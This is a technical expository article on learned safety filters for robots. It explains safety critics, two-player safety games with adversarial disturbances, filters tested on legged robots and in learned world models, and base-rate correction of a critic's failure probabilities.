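Instead of retraining the policy, a designer can leave it unchanged and place a safety filter between it and the motors. The core of the filter is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how close a given state and action bring the system to failure. The filter lets the policy's proposed action through if the critic's estimate meets a safety threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over, whose only goal is to avoid failure. The same filter can protect a robot across many tasks.

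The critic has to learn to recognize dangerous states, but a competent policy produces very few examples of them. For the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, a network that always outputs "safe" would be right 99.999% of the time but would never prevent a fall.

An adversary can simply collect training data for the critic by pushing the robot into falls, which are added to a set of ordinary safe states. The critic is then trained as a classifier that outputs the probability of failure. Alternatively, the critic can learn the value of the game between the controller and the adversary, which is the margin of safety that the controller can keep against the worst allowed disturbance.

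### The value of the safety game

Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $s$ counts as a failure, such as the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The score of a run is the smallest margin that occurs in it. The controller tries to make this score large and the disturbance tries to make it small. A sum of rewards would suit safety less well, because a hundred comfortable steps could make up for one crash. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, define the value of the game with the Isaacs equation, a Bellman equation for two players:

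$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, g(s),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big) \right\}$$

Here $u$ is the control, $d$ is the disturbance and $f$ is the function that gives the next state. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can guarantee from the next state on. The order of the maximum and minimum gives the disturbance an advantage, because it responds to a control already chosen. FREA's feasible region came from the same kind of calculation, with the sign reversed and no disturbance.

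In the earlier example, a car closes in on another at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². We now add a disturbance that can weaken its brakes. The margin is the gap between the cars.

| Most the disturbance can take off the braking | Gap needed to avoid a crash | Value at a gap of 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 6.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8.33 m | 1.67 m |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | −2.5 m |

A value of 1.67 m means that the car can keep at least that distance as long as its brakes lose no more than 2 m/s². The value does not measure how often brakes weaken, so nobody can convert it into a crash rate. If real brakes never lose more than 2 m/s² but the designer allows for 4, the filter starts braking at 12.5 m when 8.33 m would be enough, and every veto between those distances is unnecessary.

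Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, defend the worst-case reading by comparing robots with elevators, which inspectors certify for every load up to 300 kg, not for 95% of such loads. They also argue that worst-case methods are not inherently more cautious than probabilistic ones, because how cautious a method is depends on the set of conditions the designer chooses. This is true of the car as well, but it means that the result depends entirely on the choice of budget.

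### One critic and two actors

Solving the Isaacs equation exactly requires a grid over all states, which becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a legged robot needs 30 to 50. ISAACS therefore trains three neural networks in a simulator: a critic $Q(s,u,d)$, a controller and a disturbance policy.

1. An episode starts from a random state. The program picks the disturbance policy from a leaderboard of the strongest ones so far, so that the controller does not adapt to a single opponent.
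2. The controller and the disturbance act together, and the program stores every step along with the margin it led to.
3. The critic trains on stored steps to match a target, given below.
4. The disturbance policy changes to lower the critic's output. After several such updates, the controller changes once to raise it.
5. From time to time, the saved controllers and disturbances play a tournament, and the weakest drop off the leaderboard.

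The target for a step that leads to state $s'$ is

$$y = (1-\gamma)\, g(s') + \gamma \min\left\{ g(s'),\, Q(s', u', d') \right\}$$

where $u'$ and $d'$ are the actions the two policies would take next. Every step carries a margin, so the critic learns from near misses as well as from crashes. The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the learning stable. *MAGICS* (2024), a later version of the method, interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the episode ends at once through a loss of safety.

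Discounting also makes the critic too optimistic about distant dangers. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable crash takes it to −1. The discounted value $n$ steps before the crash is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is negative only in the last 68 steps, while the exact value is −1 throughout. This does no harm if crashes never become unavoidable more than 68 steps ahead. Otherwise, $\gamma$ has to be closer to 1.

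The disturbance in ISAACS observes only the state, and its advantage comes from learning faster than the controller. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also gives the disturbance the control as an input, as the equation requires. If a car can swerve left or right around an obstacle, a disturbance that sees the steering command can push against it every time, while one that doesn't has to guess the direction. *MAGICS* proves that training of this kind converges to a local solution of the game, which need not be the best overall.

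### How the learned critic compares with the exact answer

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for an exact solution on a grid of about 91 million cells. The learned critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors would cause needless vetoes rather than crashes. Under the worst disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states from which the exact controller stayed safe.

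They then compared three filters on 395 starting states from which the unfiltered policy would break a safety rule. The first vetoes whenever the critic's output is negative, and it kept the car safe in 94% of runs. The second simulates the next steps with the learned controller and disturbance and vetoes if the simulated car fails, which kept the car safe in 99% of runs. The third calculates every state that any allowed disturbance could produce over the next 50 steps, and it reached 100%.

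Vetoing when the critic's output fell below 0.05, instead of below 0, also brought the critic-based filter to 100%, with about as many interventions as the exhaustive check. But someone has to find that threshold by hand, which is difficult before deployment. The rates also somewhat overstate performance, because Hsu and colleagues chose only starting states from which the learned controller could survive the worst disturbance.

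The exhaustive check guarantees safety over the period it covers, provided that the car's equations and the disturbance limits are accurate. Simulating a single match gives no such guarantee, because the learned disturbance may not be the worst one. In the race-car tests, the simulated match ended safely for 12% of the starting states from which the learned controller would really have failed.

### Filters on four-legged robots

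The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues checks each proposed action with a single simulated match, which runs fast enough for a robot with 36 state variables. The filter simulates the action followed by the fallback policy, while the learned adversary pushes the robot throughout. It accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. In training, the adversary could apply up to 50 N to the torso.

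The physical tests on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 included tugs on the torso and irregular terrain, which had not been used in training. The critic filter in the table vetoes actions based only on the critic's output.

| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, with tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
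| Tugs up to about 55 N withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs without a fall, irregular terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce the same conditions for each method, so the comparison is rough. On irregular terrain, the critic filter intervened in 22% of time steps, but the robot still fell as often as with no filter. The gameplay filter prevented every fall there, but its successful runs took 2.5 times as long as those without a filter.

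The gameplay filter had almost no advantage on a second robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot stayed up in 8 of 10 runs with the filter and in 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's walking controller. It did not fall with either one in the runs where the tugs stayed within 50 N.

On the S40, the controller from adversarial training withstood pulls of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, while one trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 N. A fixed standing pose withstood more, 140 to 174 N, so some of the resistance to toppling comes from stopping and bracing.

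An adversary trained to beat a specific method was much harder to resist than any of these pulls. For each method, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary in simulation and ran 1,000 games. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games under random disturbances but in only 3% against the adversary trained to beat it, so the filter's internal adversary was far from the worst case. The critic filter kept the robot safe in 44% of games against the adversary trained to beat it but in 10% against the one trained to beat the gameplay filter, so the 44% also overestimated its worst-case safety. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method should not be the only safeguard for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

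The definition of success matters as much as the adversary. In simulation, the gameplay filter had no failures even when it looked only 10 steps ahead, because it required the robot to reach a stable stance within those steps. A version that only required the robot to avoid falling during those steps allowed actions that led to a fall just afterwards, and it did worse than no filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the stability requirement to a Go2 that has to jump a 25 cm gap, with a learned disturbance of up to 30 N in simulation. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that only required the robot to get across left it at risk of falling on landing. A filter that required the robot to get across and stay safe afterwards succeeded significantly more often than either.

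The adversary can also represent a real opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses *MAGICS* to train a filter for each of two robots in a touchdown game. For each filter, the other robot is the disturbance, and the filter learns nothing about how to score.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to the fallback policy only at the last moment leaves no room for errors in the critic, and it can flip back and forth between the two policies. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Oh and colleagues prove that the value of the safety game is itself a valid barrier function, and that it permits every state from which safety is possible. Their filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

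$$\min_{d} Q(s,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(s)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function whose output never exceeds its input. With $\beta(V) = 0.9V$, a car with a guaranteed margin of 2 m must keep a guaranteed margin of at least 1.8 m after the next step. It therefore starts to brake gently while it is still far away.

Finding the worst disturbance for each candidate action would take too long on a robot, so another network predicts it. The disturbance policy from the original game is unsuitable because it has only learned to respond to the final controller, and the filter may evaluate actions that this controller would never take. Oh and colleagues therefore train a new disturbance policy against many controllers saved at different points in several training runs.

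On a simulated Go2 with pushes of up to 50 N, the barrier filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% for a switching filter and 16% for no filter. With 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The adversary was also the same disturbance policy whose pushes the filter predicts. The gameplay filter's drop from over 80% to 3% against a new attacker shows how much this can matter. Oh and colleagues ran the harder test, against the best response to each filter, only on an inverted pendulum, where they could calculate that response numerically. No failure occurred in 20 runs.

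### Disturbances inside a learned world model

A simulator for a fried egg sliding off an oily spatula is hard to write, but a world model can learn one from recordings. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state for each action. The robot can then practise avoiding failures inside the model, without dropping more real eggs. However, the model has no setting for friction or mass that an adversary could change.

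*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the adversary change the model's prediction instead. A disturbance network shifts the predicted distribution towards outcomes with a lower safety value, and the critic and controller train against this network as in ISAACS.

Seo and Bajcsy limit the adversary in two ways to keep it from exploiting the model's mistakes. The shifted distribution must stay within a certain KL divergence of the original prediction, and its outcomes must resemble latent states that occurred in the recordings. Held-out recordings determine both limits. To set the KL limit, the program finds the largest gap between prediction and reality in each of 1,000 recorded drives, then chooses a value that 99% of the drives stay within. The guarantee that a new drive will also stay within the limit holds only under the same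 conditions as the recorded drives.

This was checked on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle while disturbances shift its position. The true set of unsafe states is known in this case.

| Limits on the latent disturbance | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance at all | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated KL limit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated limits | 2.3% | 6.6% |
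| Twice the calibrated KL limit | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated KL limit, but any latent state allowed | 75.9% | 0.0% |

Doubling the KL limit made the critic mark nearly three quarters of the safe states as unsafe. Dropping the requirement that latent states resemble the recordings had about the same effect, because the adversary steered the model into imaginary crashes.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and their values were hidden from the robot. The filter cut one learned policy's failures from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. A filter whose adversary could use any latent state reduced the success rate to zero.

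Preventing failures did not always raise the success rate. When Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings, 77 of them avoided failure in all 20 settings with the filter, compared with 10 without it. The success rate was 34% with the filter and 33% without, so most of the runs that the filter kept from failing did not finish the task. When a physical arm served fried eggs from spatulas with different surfaces, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

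### From a critic's output to a probability in use

A critic trained as a classifier on collected failures outputs a probability that is correct only for the mix of examples it trained on. Suppose that 1% of the states a robot meets in use lead to failure, but 50% of the states in a training set built with an adversary's help do. If the critic outputs 0.8 for a state, then out of 100 similar training examples, 80 led to failure and 20 did not. In use, failures are one fiftieth as common as in training and safe states are 1.98 times as common, so the 80 failures become 1.6 and the 20 safe examples become 39.6. The probability of failure in use is therefore 1.6/41.2, or about 3.9%.

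In general, with $p$ for the critic's output, $r$ for the share of failures in use and $r_{\text{train}}$ for their share in training:

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r/(1-r)}{r_{\text{train}}/(1-r_{\text{train}})}$$

In the example, the last factor is 1/99, so a filter that should veto actions with at least a 10% risk of failure needs a threshold of about 0.92 on the raw output. A threshold of 0.5 would veto actions with a risk of only 1%. The correction also needs a separate estimate of the failure rate $r$. If $r$ were 0.1% instead of 1%, the output of 0.8 would correspond to a failure risk of 0.4%.

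The formula corrects only for a change in the share of failures. It assumes that the failures in the training set look like the failures in use, and that the safe states in the training set look like the safe states in use. An adversary can break this assumption even if all the failures it finds are physically possible. In the following example, 50% of the training states are failures that an adversary found, and 1% of the states in use are failures.

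| State before the fall | Share of the adversary's failures | Share of natural failures | Share of safe states | Critic's output | After correction | True probability in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolted by a hard shove | 40% | 4% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaning after a steady push | 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.5% | 4.8% |

The correction overestimates the first state's risk about tenfold and underestimates the second's by nearly as much. A filter that vetoes at 2% would stop the robot after harmless jolts but would not intervene in the lean that causes half of its real falls. The impatient adversary in the sixteen-push example would produce this kind of mismatch.

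The labels can also be wrong. If the adversary keeps pushing after the robot reaches a state, a fall shows only that the state is dangerous under attack. The same state might lead to a fall in 90% of attacked runs and 2% of ordinary ones, and a critic trained on the attacked runs would learn 90%. A designer can avoid this by using the adversary only to reach unusual states, then switching it off and recording what happens under ordinary disturbances. The share of runs that fail from each state is then correct no matter how often the adversary visits that state, and the critic's output needs no base-rate correction. However, many of these runs end safely, so the training set contains fewer failures.

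### Whether the adversary's failures resemble natural ones

None of the filter experiments described here compares the states where the adversary caused failures with the states where failures occur naturally. The classifier needs these states to match, and the evidence on whether they do is indirect. The game's critic doesn't need them to match because its output is not a probability, but it still depends on whether the allowed disturbances cover those that occur in use.

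Some evidence suggests that the failures an adversary finds are a poor match for those that occur without one. The adversaries Gleave's group trained caused activations in their victims that ordinary games rarely produce. The gameplay filter failed in 11% to 16% of simulated games under random disturbances and in 97% against its bespoke attacker, so random disturbances would not have caused most of the failures in the attacked games. On the S40, the critic trained against torso pushes did not reduce falls on irregular terrain, although five falls in ten runs are too few to settle the question.

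The fall that Shi's group found in simulation also occurred on the physical ANYmal, so at least that failure state exists outside the simulator, though its frequency in the field is unknown. The driving tests by Feng's group offer a better basis for training a critic, because each crash has a weight that reflects how common it is under the traffic model.

A designer who has recorded some natural failures could test whether the adversary's failures resemble them by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, the base-rate correction is reasonable. If it does much better, the designer can use its output to identify which of the adversary's failures are over-represented and give those less weight in the critic's training. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, however, collecting 100 natural falls would take about 11 million episodes.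 That is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot, where recorded near misses might have to replace falls.
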